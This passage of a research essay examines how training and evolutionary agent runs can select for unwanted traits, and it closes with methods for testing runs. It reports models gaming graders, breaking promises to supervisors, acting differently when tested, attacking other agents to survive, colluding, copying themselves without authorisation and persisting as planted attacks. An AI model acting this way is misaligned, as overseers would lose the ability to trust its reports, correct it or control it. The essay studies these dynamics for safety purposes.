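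The outer loop was population-based training, a 2017 method that trains several learners in parallel. After a set number of steps, called the interval, the method ranks the learners and replaces the bottom 20% with copies of the top 20%. It then makes random changes to every learner's settings, such as the learning rate. Each copy includes what the original has learned as well as its settings, so behaviour is directly heritable.

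#### A game against one's past self

In the main experiment, each learner repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect, and its reward depended on its current and previous choices.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more immediate reward than cooperating, but cooperating adds 1 to the next reward. The learners adjusted their behaviour using only the immediate reward, so they should have learned to defect.

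The outer loop ranked the learners by their reward on the last step of each interval, which depends partly on the step before. A learner that cooperates with a fixed probability p earns (p − 1)/2 on average, which is −0.5 if it always defects and 0 if it always cooperates. The outer loop therefore tends to copy cooperators, even though the inner learning pushes each learner towards defecting.

Learners almost never settled on cooperation without the outer loop, but large populations often did with it. Shorter intervals strengthened the effect because the outer loop had more chances to act, and larger populations strengthened it because they contained more unusual learners to copy. Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern in a prediction problem with two targets. A bad guess about one target made the other easier to predict on the next step, and population-based training favoured learners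 that made the bad guess.

The effect appeared even when the outer loop acted after every step, with no later reward to consider. The likely reason is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its current reward includes the benefit. Single learners can show the effect without a population. In a control experiment with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, three of five single learners kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, although they too considered only immediate rewards. Because they usually repeated their last choice, they mostly compared cooperating after cooperation, which pays 0, with defecting after defection, which pays −0.5.

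#### Context swapping

To remove the incentive, Krueger and colleagues used a method they called context swapping, which moves the learners through parallel copies of the environment so that each takes over a copy another has just left. Cooperating then lowers a learner's own reward by 0.5 and raises its successor's by 1, and the successor is also its rival in the ranking. Context swapping brought cooperation close to the level seen without an outer loop.

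The exception was a population of ten learners with copying after every step, where cooperation still reached 20%. This may be because such a small population soon consists largely of close relatives, so cooperators often benefit their own copies, and because chance has more influence.

The remedy, context swapping, also worked poorly in a more complicated setting, a simulated news recommender. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers used the service more when they liked what they saw. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, it changed readers' interests more when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below.

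Even where it works, context swapping needs environments that are interchangeable and do not affect one another. It also needs more learners than steps in an interval. Otherwise, a learner can return before the next ranking to a copy of the environment it has already altered. A company with a single population of real users has no other copies to rotate learners through.

In these older experiments, the learner in the cooperation game had a single adjustable number, and the recommender was a very small neural network. The results show that an outer loop can bring out behaviour that the inner learning discourages, but they are a poor guide to how strongly this happens in current agents.

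### Strategies that spread inside one model

In reinforcement learning, a single model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Some ways of answering become more common, and the Price equation describes that change as well, although no candidate dies or has offspring. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) treats each prompt-answer pair as a member of a population. The pair's realized fitness, ω, is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average of ω is always 1. If a trait z is visible in the text, an answer's value of z is the same whichever version of the model wrote it, so the equation's second term is zero and the change in the trait's average is Cov(ω, z).

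They tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each training prompt included a hint from a supposed user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When at least half of the training hints were correct, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate evaluation. The equation closely matched this change over 100 training steps, in three runs for each level of hint accuracy. The example question has four options, so a hint that is right half the time beats guessing, and the model learned to rely on it.

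Following hints spread because it raised the score during training. It is therefore different from persistence pressure, which acts between candidates with equal scores.

#### Siding with the grader

A model can apply the same kind of shortcut to the grader, by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities training run with no safety training. Trying to please the grader and trying to do what the developers intend lead to identical behavior when the grader and developers agree. The team therefore trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other, the preferences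 are reversed.

The copies then did a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on style, such as using double quotes, although the strength of the trend varied. When the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply more responsive to whatever the documents said. In a separate comparison, a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit graders shifted towards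 the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

The team used documents partly because a capable model may recognise a grader's preference stated in the prompt as a test, and then do what it thinks the evaluator wants. In one such case, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and submitted the code the user wanted. Results like this can make a model look less interested in the grader than it is.

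Signs that a model is being graded can also trigger harmful behaviour. According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training environments they could find. The model still refused to help with terrorism or to escape onto the internet, unless a prompt told it that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

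#### Why varied training may not help

Højmark and colleagues warn that adding more kinds of training task, a common remedy for shortcuts, may fail here. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets the same reward as one that does what its developers intend, so the reward does not steer training toward the intended behavior.

Training in varied environments could even make the problem worse. Suppose a habit of working out what the grader rewards starts out 1,000 times rarer than a habit suited to one particular environment, and both earn full reward in that environment. If all the training takes place there, the ratio between the two habits stays the same. But if 90 of 100 training steps take place elsewhere, and each of those 90 multiplies the ratio of the first habit to the second by 1.1, the first ends up about five times as common as the second.

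*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical toy model, in which sufficiently varied training lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. The paper goes beyond a toy model by reporting tests on several training set-ups, but accounting for changes in a trait does not by itself show that reward-seeking will dominate a particular run.

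#### How this differs from selection in a population

Training uses an answer for an update and then discards it, so it has no equivalent of s, the chance that an evolutionary run keeps a candidate. Strategies in one model also share parameters, so rewarding a strategy in one environment can make it more common in environments where the model has never tried it. In an evolutionary run, copying one candidate does not change the others.

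An unsuccessful strategy can also remain in a model at a low probability and become common again later, while an evolutionary run that deletes the last carrier of a trait has to rediscover it. But traits in a population can spread in ways unrelated to reward, such as surviving alteration or making the run keep their carriers longer. The o3 results therefore show selection for scoring well with a grader but give no direct evidence of selection for survival.

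The two processes can still combine. Most of the evolved agents described earlier are scaffolds around a fixed language model. If reinforcement learning has already trained that model to detect graders, the evolutionary run only has to keep a scaffold that uses this ability, rather than produce the ability by chance.

### Randomised tests

Randomising a test works well when the cue is a fixed pattern in the test. In another experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, neural networks were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Food and poison always alternated, so the networks evolved to reverse their last response and ignore nearly everything they sensed. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

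It did not solve Ofria's problem, because a program that performs a task at random can still pass a random test by chance. Repeating the test makes this less likely. Suppose the run tests every child k times and deletes any child that performs the task even once, and that performing the task multiplies copying speed by g. A program that performs it with a small probability q copies itself faster by a factor of about 1 + q(g − 1), but loses a share of its children equal to about kq. It therefore has an advantage over a program that never performs the task only if g − 1 is greater than k. If the task makes copying four times as fast, three tests are enough to remove that advantage.

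This calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that programs cannot tell them from normal running. Avida tested only mutants, so exact copies presumably went untested, which would have made performing only occasionally more advantageous. Repeating tests is also a weak defence against behaviour that is rare but brings a large advantage. For example, an agent that misbehaves on one task in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of passing a test with 100 tasks.

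### Matching test and normal conditions

The alternative is to make the test indistinguishable from normal operation. This requires matching more than the inputs, because candidates may also respond to the tools they have, the length of the session or what the system does with their output.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an attempt to do this for language models. The company removes identifying details from real conversations and has different models continue them from the same point. When an agent uses a tool, a second language model simulates the response, based on a snapshot of the original files and a record of earlier tool calls. Inconsistencies in the simulated responses can still reveal that the setting is artificial, and newer models may recognize this in settings that seemed realistic to older ones. In a separate post, OpenAI says that awareness of being evaluated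 has already influenced alignment test results.

The effect can also be to make a model look worse. OpenAI found that models that often reason about how they are being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing them. A designer who finds a gap between test and normal behaviour should therefore measure its direction rather than assume it.

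An evolutionary run needs a closer match than a one-off evaluation does. An evaluation is affected by the cues that one model notices, but a run tests many variants and copies those that benefit from responding to a cue. Even if only one candidate in 1,000 responds to a small remaining difference, its descendants can become common. A designer would have to keep checking the match during the run, because passing the check with the first population is weak evidence that the hundredth would pass.

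Measuring candidates during normal running, as Ofria finally did, leaves them no separate test to recognise, but it also lets them act before they have been evaluated. That was harmless with Avida programs, but OpenAI notes that some failures of its models would be too consequential to risk in deployment. For agents that rewrite themselves, a designer can reduce this risk by keeping the entire run in a sealed environment and scoring the agents' self-editing sessions as well as their benchmark tasks. Scored behaviour then matches normal behaviour for as long as the agents stay in that environment, but selection there gives no assurance about how they will behave after release.

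## Whether today's runs are long and large enough to select for self-preservation

A run can reward survival and still end before a self-preserving trait has time to spread. Selection can favour such a trait only if candidates differ in it and pass it on, and if the run keeps candidates with the trait longer or copies them more often. That advantage must also be large enough to outweigh chance over the number of generations in the run.

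Copying alone does not meet these conditions. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) notes that a language model that copies its own weight file makes perfect copies, so selection has no variation to act on. Agents with identical weights could still differ in their prompts or memories. Hintze also built tiny language models that reproduce with errors. Each writes a short program that, when run, trains a new model to write the same text. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of 20 offspring were exact copies, and none of the altered ones worked. Hintze then added about 1,000 bytes of comments, which the computer ignores. A harmless change appeared in the comments, and all 20 children of the altered model inherited it. A large model would need billions of tokens (pieces of text) and days of processor time to teach a child in a similar way, so Hintze considers this infeasible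 for now.

### How large an advantage has to be

In a population of N equally good candidates, each has a 1/N chance that its descendants will eventually take over by luck. An advantage much smaller than 1/N hardly changes those odds. A formula that the geneticist Motoo Kimura published in 1962 gives the chance of takeover for a trait that starts in one candidate:

chance of takeover = (1 − e^(−2a))/(1 − e^(−2aN))

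Here a is the trait's advantage, so a = 0.1 means carriers leave 10% more copies per generation than non-carriers. The formula assumes that the population size is constant and a is fairly small.

| Population | No advantage | 1% advantage | 10% advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 6% | 18% |
| 80 | 1.25% | 2.5% | 18% |
| 524,288 | 0.0002% | 2% | 18% |

In a population of 20 candidates, a trait with a 1% advantage is barely more likely to take over than a trait with no advantage. It is twice as likely to take over among 80 candidates, and about 10,000 times as likely in the largest population. Even in the largest population, the trait dies out by chance 98% of the time, so it usually has to arise repeatedly before it spreads.

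Most runs are limited more by their number of generations than by their population size. In a population of 80, a trait that starts in one candidate needs about 46 generations to reach half the population with a 10% advantage, and about 440 with a 1% advantage. It would need an advantage of about 55% to get there in ten generations.

The polynomial soup of Cicala and colleagues had 524,288 programs and ran for a million epochs. Once replicators fill such a soup, each program is overwritten about every two to seven epochs, which gives at least 150,000 generations. On that estimate, a trait with an advantage of less than 0.01% could spread from one program to half the soup, although the grid would slow its spread. In a population of 80, a trait with an advantage of about 2.7%, roughly what some of those programs gained by skipping the copying step during tests, would take about 160 generations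 to spread to half the population.

The main Darwin Gödel Machine run made 80 new agents, but not 80 generations, because old agents can become parents again. If an archive kept every agent and picked parents with equal probability, the 80th new agent would be only about five generations from the starting agent, on average. The actual rule favours agents with few children, which should make lineages somewhat longer.

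Luck also has a lasting effect in such an archive. Suppose it starts with two agents, keeps all their descendants, and gives one line a 10% advantage in producing children. After 80 births, that line would have about 48 members and the other 34. But with no advantage, every split from 1–81 to 81–1 is equally likely, so that line would still have at least 48 members 42% of the time. One run of this size can reveal a very large advantage, such as the earlier 58% gap in the share of working children, but not a modest one.

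### The size of agent runs in 2026

Agent and program searches published in 2026 are mostly on the same scale. The 121 runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied produced 10,672 programs in total, with a median of 101 per run and a maximum of 118. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) describes a run of 15 iterations that takes 10 to 15 hours, and *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) sets a limit of ten generations. At any moment, the soup held more than 4,000 times as many programs as the largest of Pelleriti and colleagues' runs produced in total.

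These figures reflect budgets more than technical limits. A typical 100-iteration run in Pelleriti and colleagues' collection used about 1.7 million input tokens and 535,000 output tokens. A run 1,000 times as long would use about 1.7 billion and 535 million, which a large company could afford if the tests were cheap to run. Companies may also have run larger searches without publishing them. Generations also add up across runs when the winner of one becomes the starting point for the next.

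### Rapid selection among 20 agents

A small population can change quickly if the advantage is large. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran groups of 20 agents for 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts (standing instructions). In each round, they received a difficult arithmetic question and earned 100 units of currency for submitting any answer.

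One market fined an agent 500 units for a wrong answer, while another charged one unit per token of output. When an agent went bankrupt, the run replaced it with a new agent whose prompt was a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. A control removed two agents at random each round and chose their replacements' parents at random.

| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left |
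|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

The figures are averages over ten runs. Selection was severe. Agents started with 1,000 units, so in the second market an agent that used 309 tokens per round would go bankrupt in the fifth round, while one that used fewer than 100 never would. That market replaced about two agents per round, so the population turned over only about two and a half times during the run.

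Accuracy collapsed in the second market, although nothing there rewarded wrong answers. Shorter answers were cheaper, and this model is usually less accurate when it writes less. The agents received no feedback and did not know the payment rules, so they could not have been following a strategy. This is good evidence that selection can change a trait the payment rules did not cover, even in a run of this size. However, the experiment used one model and one kind of task. Agents could avoid bankruptcy only through their answers, and the experiment selected for brevity, not for any attempt to survive.

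In most agent runs today, a candidate also can affect its survival only through its score, so a motive to survive gives it no advantage by itself, even in a longer run or a larger population. The motive might still spread if it came with something that raises the score, as low accuracy came with brevity.

### Behaviour that comes from pretraining

The estimates above start with one carrier of a trait, so they exclude the time the trait takes to appear. That can take very long in a digital soup. But a language model can write a complex feature in one edit, and its pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) may already have given it behaviour related to survival.

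The rewriting model can also push a population in a particular direction without selection. In Pilgrim and colleagues' control runs, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant, but the model may have tended to make the prompts more elaborate each time it reworded them.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, looked for survival behaviour already present in LLM agents. They placed agents in a grid world based on Sugarscape, a simulation of creatures competing for food. Moving used two units of energy, staying still used one, and an agent that ran out died. The prompt described the rules and possible actions but didn't tell agents to survive. When food was plentiful, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced without being told to.

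In a harsher test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each did so in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. Adding a sentence that described the agent as a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%.

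The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, so each condition probably had six trials. With so few trials, a gap as large as GPT-4o's would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The prompt also listed killing another agent as a way to get its energy, so the agents did not have to come up with the attack on their own.

In another test, agents were asked to fetch treasure. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in a third of trials when the route crossed lethal poison and in every trial when it was safe. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the refusals as self-preservation overriding the task. Some agents may instead have concluded that they would die before they could finish it.

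None of this demonstrates selection, because every agent in a trial had the same model and the same standing prompt, so an attacker's children would be no more likely to attack than any other agent's. The study measures how common survival behaviour is before selection starts, which can greatly affect how long the behaviour takes to spread. A trait with a 10% advantage needs about 17 generations to reach half the population if one candidate in six already has it, and about 46 if one in 80 does.

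Selection still needs differences between candidates, and most evolved agents share one fixed language model. Those differences could come from text like the game sentence, which an agent run can vary and a child can inherit. If such a sentence changed how an agent behaved when threatened with deletion, and that behaviour affected whether the run kept the agent, selection could act on the sentence.

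*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) calls a model's training a kind of "genetic memory". In its simulations, attacks made up 9–14% of actions under moderate survival pressure and disappeared when all the agents survived but only some reproduced. This, too, looks like one trained model responding to different situations, which requires no inherited change.

### Drift towards easy reward

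Agents can also change their behaviour as they gain experience. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied agents that first follow the intended rules and then drift away from them. In one experiment, an agent could solve mathematics problems by reasoning alone, which deducted 0.2 units from its reward, or by using a coding tool, which deducted 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The agent saw a record of its earlier choices and rewards, but its weights did not change.

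The first three rows in the table show versions of the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B. Two of them had extra training to use the tool appropriately, by methods called DPO and GRPO.

| Model | Tool use, before and after five rounds of easy problems | Accuracy on hard problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45% to 25% | 55% to 50% |
| With DPO | 59% to 29% | 62% to 49% |
| With GRPO | 57% to 17% | 59% to 45% |
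| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% to 47% | 33% to 26% |

Using the tool takes 0.5 more units, so it is worthwhile on an easy problem only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 42 percentage points, while on a hard problem ten points are enough. The agents learned a habit that was sensible for easy problems and carried it over to hard ones.

In another experiment, eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude. Collusion succeeded only if enough agents joined. When two or four colluders were enough, collusion generally spread over three rounds, even among models trained to avoid it. In one run where four were required, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to eight. When six or eight were required, early attempts failed and collusion declined, often to nearly zero.

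The second result makes it fairly clear that these agents were drifting towards whatever was profitable. Han and colleagues never removed or copied an agent, and an agent that lost capital stayed in the game. All the agents therefore had the same realized fitness, so none was selected for survival over another. The strategies spread because agents learned from their own results and from one another.

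*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveys a wider range of agents that update their weights, memories, tools or designs. It counts an agent as self-evolving only if a signal such as a reward guides the changes, the changes last beyond one session, and the agent itself decides what to change and when.

The paper lists seven ways in which self-evolution can make security problems worse. Two of these resemble persistence pressure. In selective amplification, the process that picks improvements strengthens a harmful feature. In a capability ratchet, a dangerous tool stays in the agent's library through later generations because it proved useful. The second is ordinary selection by reward, unless equally useful tools differ in how easily the agent can discard them.

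Lin and colleagues also planted 40 attacks in Hermes, an open-source agent framework, and all 40 persisted. The system's failure to remove them is a serious security failure, but it doesn't show selection among the attacks, since none lasted longer than the others. Selection could occur if a run later copied some of the affected agents more often than others.

### The argument over domestication

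Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who distinguished "breeder" from "ecosystem" conditions in *PNAS* in April 2026, do not think that breeding by humans makes AI evolution safe. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release about the paper from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, animal breeders have selected for traits that do not affect the breeders' control over reproduction. AI developers, by contrast, select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive them or escape.

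Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue that any imperfect control over reproduction will select for ways around it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They therefore want "absolute and complete" central human control over AI reproduction. In their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they also propose treating variants of a model as genetic material and changing selection pressures to disfavour deception.

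An earlier paper, Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*, is more reassuring. It responds to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argued in 2023 that competition would produce selfish AIs. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, which are variation, heredity and differences in reproductive success. But dog breeding meets them too, and breeders have often selected for obedience. Boudry and Friederich argue that the deciding factor is who controls reproduction. As long as people choose which systems to copy, AI is domesticated, and its traits depend on what those people want.

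They accept that domesticated AIs can still be dangerous, since an army could breed AIs to kill. They also agree that AIs competing and reproducing without human supervision would be a grave danger.

Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* applied this argument to the paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, and *PNAS* published a condensed version of Boudry's piece in July 2026. Boudry pointed out that people chose the coding benchmarks that largely determine which agents reproduce in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Boudry answered the objection that many different people now copy and modify AI models by pointing out that crops and dogs also had thousands of independent breeders. The different preferences of the people modifying AI models could make it less likely that all AIs evolve in the same dangerous direction.

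#### Incomplete control and complete control

The antibiotic argument fits the Avida programs that evolved to get past Ofria's test. But imperfect control produces resistance only if candidates differ in a heritable ability to evade it. If a screening program fails at random, some unwanted candidates will survive, but their offspring will be no better at getting past the screen than other candidates' offspring.

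Complete control over copying can prevent unauthorised self-copying, but it cannot by itself prevent persistence pressure, which the recommendation does not address. That pressure can come from the rules that the people in control have chosen. In the sorting example, selection favoured change-tolerant code even though the run made every copy.

#### What breeders do not choose

The same example is awkward for the claim that domesticated traits depend on what breeders want. Nobody running the sorting search wanted change-tolerant code. Boudry and Friederich do mention a category that fits it better, Darwin's "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed by favouring certain animals without planning the result. Pilgrim and colleagues' token market is another case. People wrote every rule, and they got agents that were wrong 90% of the time. (The researchers did choose the task because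 they expected accuracy and token use to be linked.)

Boudry's description of the Darwin Gödel Machine as breeding is mostly right. Its selection formula also favours lines that reliably produce working children, but the designers wanted reliable successors, so this still counts as breeding. The description fits less well when agents can rewrite the rule for choosing parents, as in one experiment with hyperagents.

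Different preferences among breeders may cancel out for traits such as style or aggression, but they would offer little protection against a trait that made a system harder to discard under every breeder's rules. There is no evidence yet that such a trait has spread.

Boudry claims that a desire for self-preservation must come either from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The estimates for current agent runs support part of this, since ten generations are far too few to build such a motive through small random changes. But the low number is less reassuring if a language model already has some survival behaviour from pretraining, because selection would then only have to make it more common. Boudry and Friederich would probably not count the sudden appearance of such behaviour as Darwinian evolution, which they think requires a gradual build-up, but selection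 could still spread it afterwards.

#### The reply and the answer to it

In their published reply, Müller and colleagues repeated that breeders can test only a system's behaviour. They added that deception gives an AI leverage over people, which could help it gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation. They also cited an experiment in which models copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. They argued that this ability, although it did not evolve, opens a route to uncontrolled evolution. Because the possible harm is so large, they wanted regulation before the evidence is conclusive.

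Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answered that dog breeders also worked for thousands of years without understanding genes, and that excessive precaution does harm too, for example by delaying useful technologies. Boudry still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how close the danger is and how much breeding protects against it.

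Boudry's strongest argument is that a deployed language model's future copies do not depend on whether it deceives anyone, whereas a deceptive moth or orchid leaves more descendants because its deception works. This is a fair objection to treating every misleading answer as an evolved strategy. But inside an evolutionary run, a candidate's future copies often do depend on how it behaves under test. The Avida programs that halted had the feedback loop that Boudry says deployed models lack, and an agent run would have it too if some agents inherited a way to mislead the evaluator.

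Rana and Singh propose checking AI systems for five properties: autonomous replication, lasting inheritance, a source of variation, selection pressures, and access to outside tools or resources. These checks would help regulators see when a system has a working evolutionary loop, but not how strong selection is, because a run with ten generations and one with 150,000 could both have inheritance, variation and selection. To judge that, they would also need the population size, the number of generations and an estimate of how much a trait changes its carriers' chances of being kept or copied.

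## How to test a run for selection of survival

An experimenter with a complete record of a run can estimate how much a trait changes its carriers' chances of being kept or copied. To do so, the experimenter can compare the run with a simulated one in which chance determines everything, split selection into its effects on survival and on births, repeat the search with one rule changed, or measure a trait that the score ignores. The first two methods need almost no extra computing, so it makes sense to start with them.

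### What to record

For each candidate, the log should contain:

- its code, its parents and any other candidate it borrowed from
- the steps at which it entered and left the population, and the rule that removed it
- the score behind each decision, with the individual test results
- every later re-test, stored separately from that score
- its chance of becoming a parent at each step, whether or not the run picked it
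- its failed and rejected children

Failed children are easy to leave out of the log, but without them nobody can tell whether a trait protects code from damage. Occasional snapshots of the population are a poor substitute for a full log. Rechtsteiner and Bedau (1999), in *A Generic Neutral Model for Quantitative Comparison of Genotypic Evolutionary Activity*, note that snapshots miss short-lived types and greatly overestimate the ages of types that appear in only a few snapshots. A run with 100 agents is small enough to log in full.

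The experimenter should also choose the traits to test before looking at the results. Out of 20 irrelevant traits, one on average will pass a test with a 5% false-alarm rate.

### Comparing the run with a neutral shadow

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard introduced evolutionary activity statistics in 1992 to detect adaptation in artificial systems. The simplest version measures the activity of each type of program by counting the time steps in which it exists. If a population has three types that are 10, 40 and 400 steps old, its total activity is 450 and its mean activity is 150. Useful types should last longer than useless ones, so high counts suggest adaptation.

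Some types also last by luck, so the counts need a baseline. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, built one for Echo, a system in which simulated creatures fight, trade and mate. Their neutral shadow run works like this:

1. Whenever a creature is born in the real run, a random member of the shadow population has a child.
2. The child inherits its parent's type, unless a mutation gives it a new one. The mutation rate is the same as in the real run.
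3. Whenever a creature dies in the real run, a random member of the shadow population dies too.

They then found the activity level at which the real and shadow distributions crossed, which was 210,000 in one Echo run. Activity above that level was more common in the real run than in the shadow, so they treated it as evidence of adaptation.

Members of the shadow population are only labels with no code to execute, so an experimenter could simulate thousands of shadows for one compute-intensive agent run.

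#### Results in Tierra-like systems

*A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) applied the method to Evita, a simplified relative of Tierra without parasites. Activity in the shadow run was negligible compared with activity in the real run. Most improvements in copying speed came very early, and for the rest of the run the population drifted among equally good variants. Standish's *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that Bedau also applied the statistics to Tierra and did not find the unbounded growth in diversity seen in the fossil record.

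Echo exceeded its shadow under some settings but not others. When nearly every child had a mutation, the two looked the same, because no type lasted long enough to show an advantage. Most agent runs have this problem, since almost every new agent has different code. The counters should therefore follow inherited features, such as a tool or a sentence in a prompt, instead of whole agents. As Bedau and colleagues acknowledge, somebody has to decide beforehand what to count, so the statistics may miss a new kind of feature.

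An excess over the shadow shows that something other than chance affected which types lasted, but in a run with a score, that could be the score. To look for persistence pressure, the experimenter can shuffle the recorded lifetimes and numbers of children among candidates with similar scores. If carriers of a trait live longer or have more children in the real run than in nearly all the shuffled versions, luck probably doesn't explain the difference.

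#### Criticism of the baseline

*The Road to Everywhere* (Miconi, 2007) showed that activity can exceed the shadow even when no heritable trait is under selection. In one example, each candidate received a random score at birth, unrelated to its code. Candidates with high scores lasted a long time, and the longest-lived types lasted about ten times as long as those in the shadow, although children did not inherit their parents' scores. The same can happen in an agent run that never re-tests a candidate that scored well by luck.

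Miconi's alternative test correlates each candidate's number of grandchildren with its parent's, after removing the overlap between the two counts. Even a weak correlation, if it persists over time, suggests that candidates inherit something that affects their success. The test requires only a family tree, but in a run with 80 agents, most have no grandchildren. The inherited advantage could also be a higher score.

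Channon objected in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* that the shadow drifts away from the real population and becomes a poor guide to what chance would do in it. In Channon's system, Geb, simulated agents fight and reproduce, and the counters track the inherited rules for building their neural networks. Every 1,000 time steps, Channon reset the shadow to match the real population. A rule gained a point if it survived the interval only in the real run and lost one if it survived only in the shadow. Rules with no effect should gain and lose points equally often. Geb still showed open-ended evolution by this stricter test.

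The choice of units can also change the result. In *Flow-Lenia* (2025), which simulates moving patterns of matter, dividing activity by total mass reversed the ranking of the versions compared.

### Splitting survival from births

The experimenter can also use the log to find out how a trait spreads. Among candidates with similar scores, the experimenter compares carriers of the trait with non-carriers on the two parts of realized fitness, s and b.

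| Candidates that score about 0.5 | Kept for the next step (s) | New children in the next population (b) | Total (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the trait | 0.85 | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| Without it | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.97 |

In this invented example, carriers have slightly fewer children, but the trait spreads because carriers stay in the population longer. Averaging over all the score groups gives the run's persistence pressure, as in the earlier Price equation calculation.

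The experimenter can split births further, into how often the run picks a candidate as a parent and what share of its children survive. The change-tolerant sorting programs' whole advantage was that a larger share of their children survived. In an archive that keeps everything, candidates can differ only in births. A record of each candidate's chance of being picked is especially useful there, because the experimenter can compare those chances directly, without the random variation in which candidates were actually picked.

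Testers should group candidates twice, once by the score the run used and once by their average score on independent re-tests. The first grouping shows whether the rules favour a trait among candidates with similar scores in the run. The second can reveal the advantage that erratic candidates get from lucky scores, which the first hides. But with only a few re-tests, each re-test group will still contain candidates of different ability, so selection for a trait that simply improves performance may look like selection for persistence.

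This test cannot establish that the trait causes candidates to last longer. The trait may be common among long-lasting candidates because it occurs alongside an unmeasured feature.

### Changing one rule at a time

Repeating the run with a different rule gives better evidence of cause. The starting population, tests and budget should stay the same.

| Rule | Possible change | Expected result if the rule favoured the trait |
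|---|---|---|
| Retention | Give every candidate the same lifetime | Carriers no longer last longer |
| Choice of parents | Pick at random among equal scorers | The run no longer picks carriers more often |
| Copying | Have one fixed agent write every child | Carriers' children no longer survive more often |

The fixed-editor version of the Darwin Gödel Machine is an example of the third change.

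A new rule usually has side effects. Making lifetimes equal, for instance, may speed up turnover, so the experimenter should compare the runs after the same number of generations as well as after the same number of steps. Two rules may also favour the same trait, so changing only one of them could make little difference. The experimenter can check for this by testing every combination of changes, which takes eight versions of the run for three changes.

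A test takes less compute if it starts with pairs of agents that are identical except for the trait, because the experimenter does not have to wait for the trait to appear. Clune and colleagues did much the same with mutation rates in Avida. Replaying individual decisions from the log under a different rule takes even less compute. A replay shows which candidates that rule would have kept, but not what their descendants would have been like.

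### Measuring a trait the score never saw

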